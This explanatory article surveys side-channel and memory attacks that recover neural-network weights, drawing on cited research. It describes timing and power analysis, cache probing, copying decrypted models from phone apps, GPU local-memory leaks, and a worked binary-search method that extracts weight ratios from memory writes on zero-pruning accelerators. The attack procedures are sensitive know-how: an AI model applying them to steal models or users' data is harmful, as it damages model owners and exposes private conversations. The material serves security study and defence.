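# Side-channel attacks that recover the weights of deployed neural networks

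## What does a deployed neural network leak while it runs?

A neural network is a computer program that calculates with a large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as recognising faces or continuing a text, and from then on they determine what it computes. Companies often keep the weights secret even when they let anyone use the network. They encrypt the file that holds the weights, and customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. But the machine that runs the network still has to fetch the weights and calculate with them, which takes time, moves data between chips, draws electric power and gives off faint radio signals. A side-channel attack is an attempt to work out the weights from effects like these.

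### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and then adds one further number, the bias. Training sets the bias too, so people usually count it among the weights (or parameters, which means the same). The sum then goes through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Written out, with inputs x, weights w and bias b:

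output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A partial sum is the running total as a neuron adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the first product is 1, and adding the second product, −3, gives −2. The bias brings this to −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the second input falls to 1, the sum becomes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the neuron outputs 1.

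An attacker can learn something about even this tiny neuron's weights and bias without seeing them. Suppose the attacker chooses the inputs and can tell only whether the output is zero. They hold the first input at 2, raise the second, and find that the output reaches zero when the second input is 2. So 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0, which is one equation in three unknowns. Other inputs give other equations, but equations of this kind fix only the ratios between the weights, not their size.

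Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write a layer as g(Aa + B), where a is the list of inputs, A the table of weights, B the list of biases and g the activation function. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a separate weight for every input, so 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs need a million weights. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, needs far fewer because it slides a small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. This reuse also helps an attacker. *Kraken* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks, notes that many sums depending on the same weights provide more information about them.

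The architecture of a network is the number, type and size of its layers, and how they connect. Two networks with the same architecture can do quite different things because their weights differ. The architecture is often less of a secret than the weights, since many products build on a published design. But an attacker generally needs to know it before trying to extract the weights. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a review of physical attacks on neural networks, found that every method for extracting weights either recovered the architecture along the way or assumed that the attacker knew it.

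### The path of the weights through a computer

Inference is running a trained network on an input to get an output. Before it can start, a program copies the weights from a disk or flash chip into main memory. Encrypted weights must also be decrypted before the arithmetic begins. Large networks usually run on an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of calculation, most often a graphics processor (GPU). According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights of a large language model cross the PCIe bus, the high-speed link between the host computer and the GPU, when the service starts. They then stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory, and the GPU reads them again on every pass through the network.

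From there the weights go through caches, which are small, fast memories for data in current use, and into registers, the tiny memories that feed the arithmetic circuits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 80 GB of main memory for an A100, an Nvidia GPU, 40 to 60 MB for the cache shared by a whole GPU, and about 256 KB of registers for each processing block. A large model doesn't fit in the cache, so the chip has to keep fetching weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) explains that the processor must read all of it to produce a single token (a word or part of a word), while the other data it moves for that token comes to less than 1.4 GB. The weights arrive in chunks, which the chip holds in on-chip memory close to the arithmetic units, according to *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025). On a small device such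 as a microcontroller, the weights may go almost straight from built-in memory to the registers.

What an observer could pick up changes along the way.

| Place | What happens to the weights | What someone could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | They sit in a file | Contents, if the file has no encryption |
| Main memory | A program loads and reads them | Addresses and timing; contents, with access to the memory |
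| Bus to the accelerator | They cross to the accelerator's memory | Size and timing of transfers; contents, if the bus has no encryption |
| Accelerator memory | The chip reads them for each inference | Addresses and timing; contents, with access to the memory |
| Caches | The chip keeps recent data close by | Which parts of the cache are in use, from the speed of later reads |
| Registers and arithmetic units | The chip multiplies and adds | Duration, power draw and electromagnetic emissions |

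Addresses are visible because a memory chip must receive an item's location before it can deliver the item. Cache use affects timing because read times depend on where the data is stored. *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that a GPU takes about 200 clock cycles to read from its shared cache, 400 from its main memory and 10,000 from the host's memory. Power use and emissions reveal information because current flows when transistors switch, and how many switch depends partly on the values in the calculation.

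Any one of these signals may be faint or ambiguous, but a deployed network uses the same weights for every request, perhaps millions of times, so an observer can average out the noise over many measurements. The weights are a much less convenient target during training because they keep changing.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended, observable effect of a computation that depends on the secrets the computation handles. It can be physical, like power draw, or logical, like a memory access pattern. A memory access pattern includes the sequence of addresses a program reads and writes and the timing of each access, but not the data read or written.

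The idea comes from attacks on cryptographic devices in the 1990s. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that the time a computer takes to perform operations with a secret key can reveal the entire key. Some encryption software works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. An attacker who knows the messages can guess the next part of the key, calculate how long that step should have taken for each message, and subtract this from the measured times. The subtraction reduces the variation in times between messages if the guess is right and increases it if the guess is wrong. With batches of 250 timings, this test favoured the right guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. The attacker then repeats the process for the next part of the key, using the same measurements.

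Three years later Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, did something similar with the power consumption of smart cards, the chip cards used for payment and identification. A trace is a recording of the signal during one operation. In a single trace they could make out, by eye, all 16 rounds of DES, then a widely used encryption standard. Individual data bits affected the signal much less, so they guessed part of the key, sorted about a thousand traces into two groups by the bit value the guess predicted, and compared the groups' averages. The difference between the averages had spikes if the guess was right and was almost flat if it was wrong. They extracted keys from almost 50 products this way.

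An attacker targeting a neural network wants its weights instead of a key. Inference multiplies by the same weights repeatedly, which may produce physical signals that depend on their values (*Guess My Weight*, 2026). In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied timing and electromagnetic measurements to two common types of network. Attacks on individual weights mostly use correlation power analysis, which developed from the smart-card method and compares predicted signals with measured ones. Scale is the obvious difficulty, since a common encryption key has 16 bytes and a large network has billions of weights. The earlier power and electromagnetic attacks reviewed in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) had recovered only small numbers of weights.

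Researchers define "side-channel attack" differently. Horváth and colleagues limit the term to passive observation and exclude fault attacks, in which the attacker causes errors in the hardware. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes faults among the hardware side channels.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, read the weights directly from traffic they recorded on an unencrypted bus between a computer and its GPU. They had to do a lot of decoding because the data formats were undocumented, but they did not have to infer any weight from a side effect. Encrypting the bus would hide the traffic's contents, but it would not change how much power the chip draws once it has decrypted the weights and started multiplying.

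An attacker can also try to steal a model just by sending it inputs and studying the outputs, but no number of these queries can determine its exact weights. For example, doubling the earlier neuron's weights to 1 and −2 and its bias to 2 doubles its output. If the weights that the next layer applies to this output are then halved, the network behaves exactly as before. Jagielski and colleagues point out that any ReLU network has many such equivalents, which queries cannot distinguish. A power measurement could in principle distinguish them, because the chip handles different bit patterns in each case. Many side-channel attackers also use queries, choosing the inputs and measuring the hardware while it responds.

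### Three kinds of attacker

An attacker may have physical possession of the device. Companies increasingly put trained networks into cameras, drones and cars, which a buyer can take to a laboratory. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes a typical case in which the attacker can feed in inputs and measure power or emissions but cannot tamper with the chip or copy out its memory. Brief access might be enough to set up the measurement. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. They also list the usual assumptions of such attacks, including an identical second device to practise on and a target without countermeasures, both of which favour the attacker.

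An attacker may instead rent space on the same cloud machine as the victim and run ordinary software there, without physical access to the hardware. The attacker has no permission to read the victim's memory, but their programs share the processor's cache. By timing their own program's reads, the attacker can tell which memory the victim's program has been using. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) used this method to narrow down a network's architecture.

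The most powerful software attacker controls the operating system or the host computer, as a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder with administrator rights would. Such an attacker can normally read the weights from memory, unless the owner puts the network in an enclave, a hardware-isolated region meant to protect code and data even from the operating system. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker of this kind against an enclave. Their attacker can interrupt the program after every instruction and see which pages of memory it has used, without physical access. They consider power and electromagnetic measurements less relevant to data centres, where operators guard the servers closely. That is reasonable for outsiders, but a dishonest cloud operator would also have physical access to the servers.

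### What attackers want

Some attackers want only the architecture. Others want the weights, through either exact extraction, which recovers them bit for bit, or approximate extraction, which recovers a model that behaves like the original although its weights differ.

The strictest form of approximate extraction is functionally equivalent extraction, which Jagielski and colleagues define as producing a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Fidelity is a looser goal, requiring the copy to match the original only on the inputs that matter, including its mistakes. Accuracy is looser still, since the copy must do the task well but may make quite different mistakes. Accuracy can be enough for a thief who wants a working product, while someone who plans to fool the original needs fidelity. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a researcher at Binghamton University, argues on the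 blog Computer Architecture Today that exact recovery is practically impossible for large networks and that matching behaviour is the realistic goal. He writes that coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, are often enough to support other methods of reaching that goal. *Kraken* makes the related point that the attacker needs only a subset of the weights in many practical settings.

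The most obvious reason to steal a network's weights is money. Rakin puts the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at more than $100 million, and a thief gets the result without paying for the computing, data or experts. Costs have kept rising since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database but finds slower growth, with the cost of the most expensive training run up roughly tenfold since GPT-4, though these estimates are quite uncertain. Such costs apply to giant models in data centres, where recovering a useful share of the weights is hardest. The network in a camera costs far less to train, but an attacker can examine the camera on a workbench.

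Having the weights also makes other attacks easier. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Someone who has the weights can calculate which change will work instead of finding it by trial and error. Spielman and colleagues mention spam filters and intrusion detection as targets.

A deployed network can also leak its training data, because traces of that data can remain in the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. Model inversion reconstructs data from a network's outputs or internal behaviour, for example a recognisable face from a face-recognition system. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. If the network was trained on the files of a clinic for one disease, a positive result can reveal that a person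 has that disease.

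## Why do encryption and access control leave the weights exposed?

Companies protect their weights with encryption and access control. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Access control limits who may do what, such as which programs may open a file or how many inputs a customer may send to a network in an hour. Both stop a lot of ordinary theft. But a processor normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and access control applies only to requests made to the system.

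### What each protection covers

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (moving between machines or chips) and in use (being computed on). Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that until recently, only data at rest and in transit was protected. Memory encryption and enclaves are attempts to protect data in use as well.

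| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the stored file | Reading a copied file or a stolen disk | Everything after a program decrypts the file |
| Encryption in transit | Reading recorded traffic on a network or bus | Both ends of the link, and the size and timing of transfers |
| Memory encryption | Reading the contents of the memory chips | Addresses and timing, and the processor itself |
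| Enclave | Reading by other software, including the operating system | Effects that other software or instruments can observe |
| File and memory permissions | Reading by programs without the right to do so | Administrators, and often the owner of the device |
| Query interface | Downloading the weights | Whatever the outputs and the hardware reveal |
| Rate limit | Sending very many queries | Measurements taken while other people use the network |

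### Decrypted models in phone apps

The simplest way around an encrypted file is to wait until a program decrypts it and then copy the result from memory. This is easy on phones because the attacker can install the app on a phone they control.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. They identified encrypted model files by measuring each file's entropy, or how random its bytes look. On a scale from 0 to 8, encrypted files score very close to 8, while most unencrypted model files score between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could copy the models by unpacking the app.

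The researchers then tried to extract the encrypted models by using standard tools to search each app's memory while it ran. They deliberately kept the method simple, to see what an attacker with moderate skills could do. Many of the 82 apps they chose never ran a model during the tests, in some cases because signing up required a local bank account or phone number. The model did run in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered a decrypted copy from 18 of them, or 62% (the paper gives 66%, which does not match its own counts). Many apps license the same models from the same suppliers, so these 18 models were in use in 347 apps.

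One lending app encrypted its models individually, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Most of the recovered models were still in memory just before it was released, which suggests that developers weren't trying to erase them after use. The researchers contacted 12 major vendors. Five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

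The 62% is not a general success rate, however. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), the 2024 study found that methods based on memory or side channels worked in test conditions but often failed on real apps. *THEMIS* (2025), a study of watermarks for stolen models, tried an existing memory-copying method, which failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked the information needed to run them, and some apps used decryption functions that the method did not recognise. A more patient attacker could probably solve these problems, since the decrypted weights were presumably somewhere in memory.

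Unencrypted models are still common, even from large companies. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and related data from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 of them. Apple seals the part of the disk that holds its built-in models, but the seal only stops people from changing the files, not from reading them, and anyone can download the system images. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) took the model behind a Google service that blurs nude pictures on Android phones straight from storage. They used its weights to calculate changes to images that would fool it. Encryption would have made the file harder to find, they write, but someone with full control of the phone can intercept a model as it loads. Most model-loading software is open source, so finding the right moment is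 fairly easy.

### Data left behind on a GPU

Decrypted data can also leak through a flaw in the hardware or its drivers. GPUs have a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits, called local memory, where a program keeps numbers it is about to reuse. Some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that another program on the same machine could read the data left there. The attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs.

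The researchers demonstrated this with a language model of 7 billion weights on an AMD GPU, after replacing one of the software's multiplication routines with a more typical version of their own. Their program could collect about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of work, or 181 MB for each query to the model. Much of this was not weights, and they estimate that an attacker could get 2.5 MB of weights from each of the 33 layers, or about 80 MB in total. That is less than 2% of the whole model, which takes up more than 4 GB when stored at five bits per weight.

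That is far too little to rebuild a secret model, but enough to recognise a public one. The attacker can then download the public model's weights and needs only the numbers entering its last layer. These took up 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory, so Sorensen and Khlaaf could reconstruct most of the text that the victim's model was writing. The attack therefore threatened users' conversations more immediately than the weights.

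The flaw affected Apple, Qualcomm and AMD devices, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were unaffected. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, Qualcomm had issued a patch for some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still working on one. The remedy is to wipe local memory in the same step in which a program finishes. One AMD driver wiped it in a separate job, so another program could read the memory first.

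In LeftoverLocals and the phone attacks, the attacker reads the data itself, so they are not side channels. Stricter isolation or erasing data promptly can prevent this, at least in principle. A side channel can remain even when no one else can read the memory.

### Why side channels get past both protections

Suppose that a company makes none of these mistakes. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, assume that the target's code is secure, so that the attacker cannot get the weights through a programming error. They still recovered weights by measuring a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The general argument for why this is possible has three steps:

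1. An ordinary processor can calculate only with decrypted weights, so it must decrypt them before use.
2. Encryption hides the contents of data. By itself, it does not hide the addresses, the timing or the physical effects of using that data.
3. Access control governs requests made through an interface. Someone who measures the hardware makes no such request.

The processor must decrypt the weights before computing with them because ordinary encryption destroys the arithmetic relationships between numbers, which is part of what makes it secure. For example, a weight of 5 is 0101 in binary. Flipping its bits wherever a secret key, 0110, has a 1 encrypts it as 0011, or 3. If the processor multiplies this by an input of 2, it gets 6, or 0110. Decrypting that with the same key gives 0, but 5 times 2 is 10.

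Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing are exceptions. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers that produce the right answer in encrypted form. Secret sharing splits each weight between computers that keep their parts private from each other. A weight of 7 could become 52 on one computer and −45 on another. For an input of 5, they calculate 260 and −225, which add up to 7 × 5 = 35. Neither computer holds the weight, so measuring only one of them would not reveal it. Real schemes choose the shares at random and use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so that one share reveals nothing about the weight. ReLU is harder, because applying it to each part separately would give 260 and 0, which do not add up to 35, so the computers have to exchange further messages.

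Both methods protect the weights only if the weights are among the data they keep hidden. Some systems encrypt the customer's input but leave the weights readable on the server, which protects the customer but not the network's owner. Computing with either method is also much slower than ordinary arithmetic, so most deployed networks still run on decrypted weights.

Memory encryption is a good test of the argument's second step because it keeps the weights encrypted almost all the way to the arithmetic. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the usual method, which they adapt for neural-network accelerators:

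V = U ⊕ AES<sub>k</sub>(PA ∥ VN)

Here U is a block of data, such as some weights, and V is the encrypted version that goes into memory. The symbol ⊕ means the same bit-flipping as in the example above. AES, a standard encryption method, uses the secret key k to turn the block's physical address, PA, joined to a version number, VN, into a string of bits that looks random. The version number goes up whenever the processor writes to that address. Because the string depends on both the address and the version number, the same data looks different at each address and after each write. To read the block, the processor generates the same string and flips the bits back. In the design by Hua and colleagues this happens inside the accelerator, so even someone who controls all the software or has access to the memory chips cannot read the weights.

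The method hides U but not PA, because the memory chip still needs PA. An observer between the accelerator and its memory can therefore see which blocks the accelerator reads, in what order and when. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used such access patterns to reverse-engineer a network with encrypted weights. Encrypted buses have a similar limitation. Nvidia's GPUs change part of the encryption's input with every message so that identical messages look different, but this does not hide the messages' size or timing.

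Encrypting a bus removes some physical leakage because its signals then depend on scrambled bits, from which an observer without the key can learn nothing useful about the weights. That protection ends where the chip decrypts the weights, and the decryption circuit may give an attacker a new target. A single short key can protect billions of weights, and attackers have recovered keys of this kind from smart cards by measuring power use. An attacker who recovered the key to an encrypted model file could decrypt every weight exactly, without measuring any of them. Encryption also doesn't hide memory addresses or even out power use, so designers have to add separate techniques for those.

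Under access control, the operating system checks permissions when a program asks to read a file or an area of memory, and a query interface decides what to send back to a customer. Neither control applies when someone holds a probe near the chip, or when a program times its own reads from a shared cache. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that side-channel attacks need neither a software flaw nor direct access to the model.

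Rate limits can also hinder side-channel attackers, since many of them need to send queries. The attack by Horvath and colleagues requires varied inputs that the attacker knows. If the network stores its weights as 8-bit integers, the attacker must also choose those inputs to keep the work manageable, but this isn't necessary for 16-bit floating-point weights. Limiting queries or keeping other users' inputs secret could slow such an attack. But a camera that the attacker has bought would have to enforce its own limit, because a limit on the company's server doesn't affect it.

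Access control can also prevent measurements if it restricts who can get near the hardware or share it. A locked server room keeps probes away from the chips, and a customer who rents a whole machine does not share its caches with other customers. These measures are hard to apply to products that buyers take home.

### Enclaves and confidential GPUs

An enclave combines encryption and access control in hardware. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), for example, protect a whole virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares a physical machine with others. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has and detects attempts to alter that memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts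 the bus between the CPU and GPU.

The owner of the weights also needs to know that the enclave is genuine before sending the decryption key. To show this, the processor and the GPU produce signed reports of their identity and the software they are running, a process called attestation. If the reports are valid, the owner can release the key and the enclave can decrypt the weights. A cloud operator who copied the file beforehand would have only the encrypted version.

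The set-up of an enclave determines whom it treats as untrusted. In a design for running AI software in the cloud, Nvidia treats the host's operating system and the cloud provider as untrusted. But Nvidia's documentation also describes a set-up for AI companies that control the whole host. In that set-up, the company's own administrators are trusted, so the enclave would not protect the weights from them.

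Sources disagree on whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says they do, but that the previous generation's H100, Nvidia's first widely used confidential GPU, does not. Jain and colleagues (2026) say both generations keep the weights unencrypted behind access rules, because encrypting every read would make the GPU too slow. The difference matters to an attacker trying to tap the memory directly, which is hard on the H100 because Nvidia puts the memory and the processor in one package. It matters much less for power or electromagnetic measurements, since the GPU multiplies by decrypted weights in both cases.

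Nvidia promises only limited protection against physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the confidential mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as those using interposers, devices that sit on a bus and record its traffic. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and a probe that picks up a chip's emissions seems to belong in that category.

The section on side-channel attacks describes three precautions the GPU takes in confidential mode. The GPU blocks the paths by which a server's remote-management chip could reach a customer's data, disables a debugging port, and switches off the performance counters, which record the GPU's activity and could help an attacker infer what it is doing. These are sensible precautions against an attacker who works through software or management tools, but the section does not discuss power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

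When Horvath and colleagues reported their electromagnetic attack, Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. A data centre can follow that advice, but the attack targeted Jetson boards, small computers for products sold to customers, such as drones and cameras.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how the protections work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from incomplete information in various sources. Only one component was open source, and the paper had to rely on informed speculation for some of the others.

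Newer systems encrypt more of the hardware's connections. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs announced in 2026, encrypts every bus. This helps against someone recording the traffic, but an enclave can also leak information to software. The attack by Spielman and colleagues was possible because the operating system still managed the enclave's memory, though it could not read the contents.

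## What do memory access patterns reveal about the weights?

Memory encryption hides the data an accelerator reads and writes, but not the addresses or timing. In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) considered an accelerator that runs convolutional networks and keeps its data in separate memory chips. The attacker can feed the accelerator inputs and see the address and time of each memory transfer, and whether it is a read or a write. This was enough to narrow the architecture down to a short list. On accelerators with one common optimisation, it also revealed a lot about the weights.

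An attacker can observe memory accesses by attaching a probe to the bus between the accelerator and its memory. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that this does not work when the memory is in the same package as the processor. The attack is therefore better suited to small accelerators with separate memory chips, like those in cameras.

### Recovering the architecture

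A feature map is the grid of numbers that enters or leaves a convolutional layer. The accelerator writes a layer's output feature map to memory, and the next layer reads it back as its input. So when the accelerator starts reading addresses it has just written, a new layer has begun.

The traffic also shows what each area of memory is for. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the chip reads the weights but never writes them, reads the input feature map when a layer starts, and mostly writes the output feature map. Each of these occupies a continuous block of addresses, so an attacker can tell its size from the length of the block. Skip connections are visible too, because the chip returns to a block it wrote several layers earlier.

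The sizes then limit what the layer can look like. The widths of the input and output feature maps are related by a simple formula:

output width = (input width − F + 2P) / S + 1

Here F is the width of the filter, P is the padding (how many rows of extra values surround the input), and S is the stride (how many pixels the filter moves at a time). The attacker sees only totals such as width × width × number of channels, and different layers can have the same totals.

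An attacker who sees only how much data a layer uses cannot always work out the layer's structure. For example, in the version of AlexNet (an image-recognition network from 2012) that Hua and his co-authors analysed, the second layer applies 256 filters of 5 × 5 pixels to 96 input channels, so it has 614,400 weights. It then shrinks the result by pooling, which keeps one value from each small window, and outputs 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 numbers. A layer with 64 filters of 10 × 10 pixels and no pooling would also have 614,400 weights and would output 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 numbers.

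The time a layer takes depends largely on how many multiplications it performs, so the attacker can rule out other candidates whose multiplication counts are far too high or too low for the measured time. Timing doesn't help much to distinguish these two, because their counts are close, at about 448 million and 415 million.

Hua and colleagues were left with 24 candidate structures for AlexNet as a whole. There were two options for the first layer, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth. When trained, the 24 candidates labelled between 46.5% and 58.8% of test images correctly on the first guess. An attacker with suitable training data could therefore train them all and keep the most accurate, without knowing which was the original.

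They also attacked SqueezeNet, a newer network that is about as accurate as AlexNet with a fiftieth of the weights. It contains eight building blocks called fire modules. If each module could have a different structure, testing every combination would take too much computation. But designers usually repeat a block unchanged, and assuming this left only nine candidates. Training each candidate for three passes through the data, instead of the usual 70 or so, was enough to show clear differences in accuracy.

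### From missing zeros to weights

An accelerator's memory traffic doesn't depend on the values of the weights unless the chip uses zero pruning, a hardware optimisation that skips storing or computing values equal to zero. Without it, two copies of AlexNet trained for different tasks would produce the same traffic. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so feature maps contain many zeros, and several accelerator designs save time and energy by not writing the zeros to memory.

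*Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple storage format that compresses each output channel separately and keeps only its non-zero values. The number of writes for a channel then depends on how many of its outputs are positive, because ReLU sets the rest to zero. An observer can learn this number by counting the channel's memory accesses.

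An attacker who controls the inputs can use this to find the point at which an output switches between zero and non-zero. Suppose they set every input of a neuron to zero except one, x, with weight w. The neuron's output is max(0, wx + b), where b is the bias. It switches at the input x* for which the sum is exactly zero:

wx* + b = 0, so x* = −b/w and w/b = −1/x*

For example, if w = 0.5 and b = −0.2, then x* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For inputs above 0.4, the neuron's output is positive and the chip writes it to memory. At 0.4 or below, the output is zero and the chip does not write it. An attacker who finds this threshold can compute w/b = −1/0.4 = −2.5, which matches the true ratio, 0.5/−0.2.

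Binary search finds x* quickly. The attacker starts with two inputs on either side of x*, here 0 (no write) and 1 (a write), and tries the midpoint. Whether the midpoint causes a write shows which half contains x*, and the attacker repeats the search on that half.

| Input tried | Sum (hidden from the attacker) | Write? | x* must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.075 | No | 0.25 and 0.5 |
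| 0.375 | −0.0125 | No | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.01875 | Yes | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

Each try halves the range, so ten tries locate x* to within about 0.001. The attacker can locate x* only as precisely as they can vary the input. If the input is a pixel with 256 brightness levels, the search ends after eight tries, and the attacker knows only that the ratio is between about −2.48 and −2.5.

If w and b are both negative, the sum is negative for every positive x, so the output never switches. The attacker can still recover w/b by also using an input whose ratio they already know. Suppose the neuron above has a second weight, w₂ = −0.5. Holding the first input at 1 raises the sum to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and increasing the second input to 0.6 brings it back to zero. So w₁ + 0.6w₂ + b = 0. Dividing by b and substituting w₁/b = −2.5 gives w₂/b = 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, the correct ratio.

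A neuron may also have such a large positive bias that no permitted input makes its sum negative, so it is always on and has no switching point. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which also recovers weights from switching points, must treat such neurons separately. Its method requires every weight to appear in at least one equation with a non-zero input, because a weight multiplied by zero does not affect the sum.

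Convolutional layers are harder to attack because they apply the same filter at many positions. One bright pixel affects several outputs, each through a different weight, and the number of writes doesn't show which output has switched. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting at a corner of the image. If there is no padding, only one output depends on the corner pixel, through the filter's corner weight. With a stride of 1, the next pixel affects two outputs, one through the corner weight, which the attacker now knows, and one through a new weight. The attacker can predict when the known weight will make its output switch, so the other switch must come from the new weight. They can continue this way across the filter.

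The number of queries is large but manageable. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights each. Ten queries per weight would require about 350,000 inferences, which would take about an hour on a chip that processes 100 images a second. The real number could be smaller, because every input tests all 96 filters at once.

### Why only the ratios come out

A neuron with weight 0.5 and bias −0.2 switches at an input of 0.4. So does a neuron with weight 5 and bias −2, or any other whose weight and bias are the same positive multiple of 0.5 and −0.2. Every equation the attacker collects has zero on one side, so multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same number leaves every equation true, however many there are.

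The signs are easier. If all the inputs are zero, only the bias is left, so a write means that the bias is positive. The signs of the weights then follow from the ratios. (The method in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* gets the weights up to a positive or negative factor, and has to work out the sign of that factor separately.)

To find the scale, the attacker needs a second known threshold. Suppose the accelerator has an adjustable cut-off, and the attacker can change it so that the chip stores only outputs above 0.1. The neuron's output now appears when 0.5x − 0.2 = 0.1, which happens at x = 0.6. The attacker has two equations:

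0.4w + b = 0
0.6w + b = 0.1

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.2w = 0.1, so w = 0.5 and b = −0.2. With only a single known cut-off of 0.1, the attacker would learn just the ratio of w to b − 0.1. They need two different cut-offs, or the true value of the bias or one weight from another source. Spielman and colleagues also choose inputs that push a neuron's sum to known thresholds, but they detect the crossings from which memory pages a program uses.

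Without the scale, an attacker cannot recover the exact weights, but this may not matter if they only want a copy that behaves the same. The next layer can compensate for a wrong scale, as with the doubled and halved weights described earlier, so the attacker can set each bias to 1 or −1 and calculate the weights from the ratios.

Deeper layers are harder to attack, though. To calculate the inputs to the second layer, the attacker must already have extracted the first layer correctly. They also can't set those inputs one at a time, because they have to find images that make the first layer produce the values they want. Every error in the first layer also shifts the apparent switching points in the second. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the ratios from the 2018 attack as remarkably precise, but conclude only that the ratios significantly narrow the uncertainty about the weights. That seems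 fair, since ratios for one layer are far from a working copy of a deep network.

### Why dense networks do not leak their weights this way

An accelerator without zero pruning writes every output, including the zeros. It uses the same addresses in the same order regardless of the input or the weights. Two networks with the same architecture therefore produce identical memory access patterns, and no choice of inputs would help an attacker tell their weights apart.

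According to Lee and colleagues, accelerators generally follow a fixed schedule, and their instructions contain no conditional branches. On some microcontrollers, ReLU takes a different amount of time for positive and negative values, but an accelerator can use a dedicated circuit that always takes the same number of clock cycles. The timing then reveals little more than how long each layer takes. One exception is Intel's AMX, a matrix unit built into some of its processors. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2026) found that AMX's timing depends on the values it handles.

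Developers often prune unimportant weights from a network before they release it. If the chip stores the remaining weights in compressed form, the amount of data it reads shows roughly how many there are in each layer. But the chip skips the same pruned weights for every input, so an attacker has no threshold to search for.

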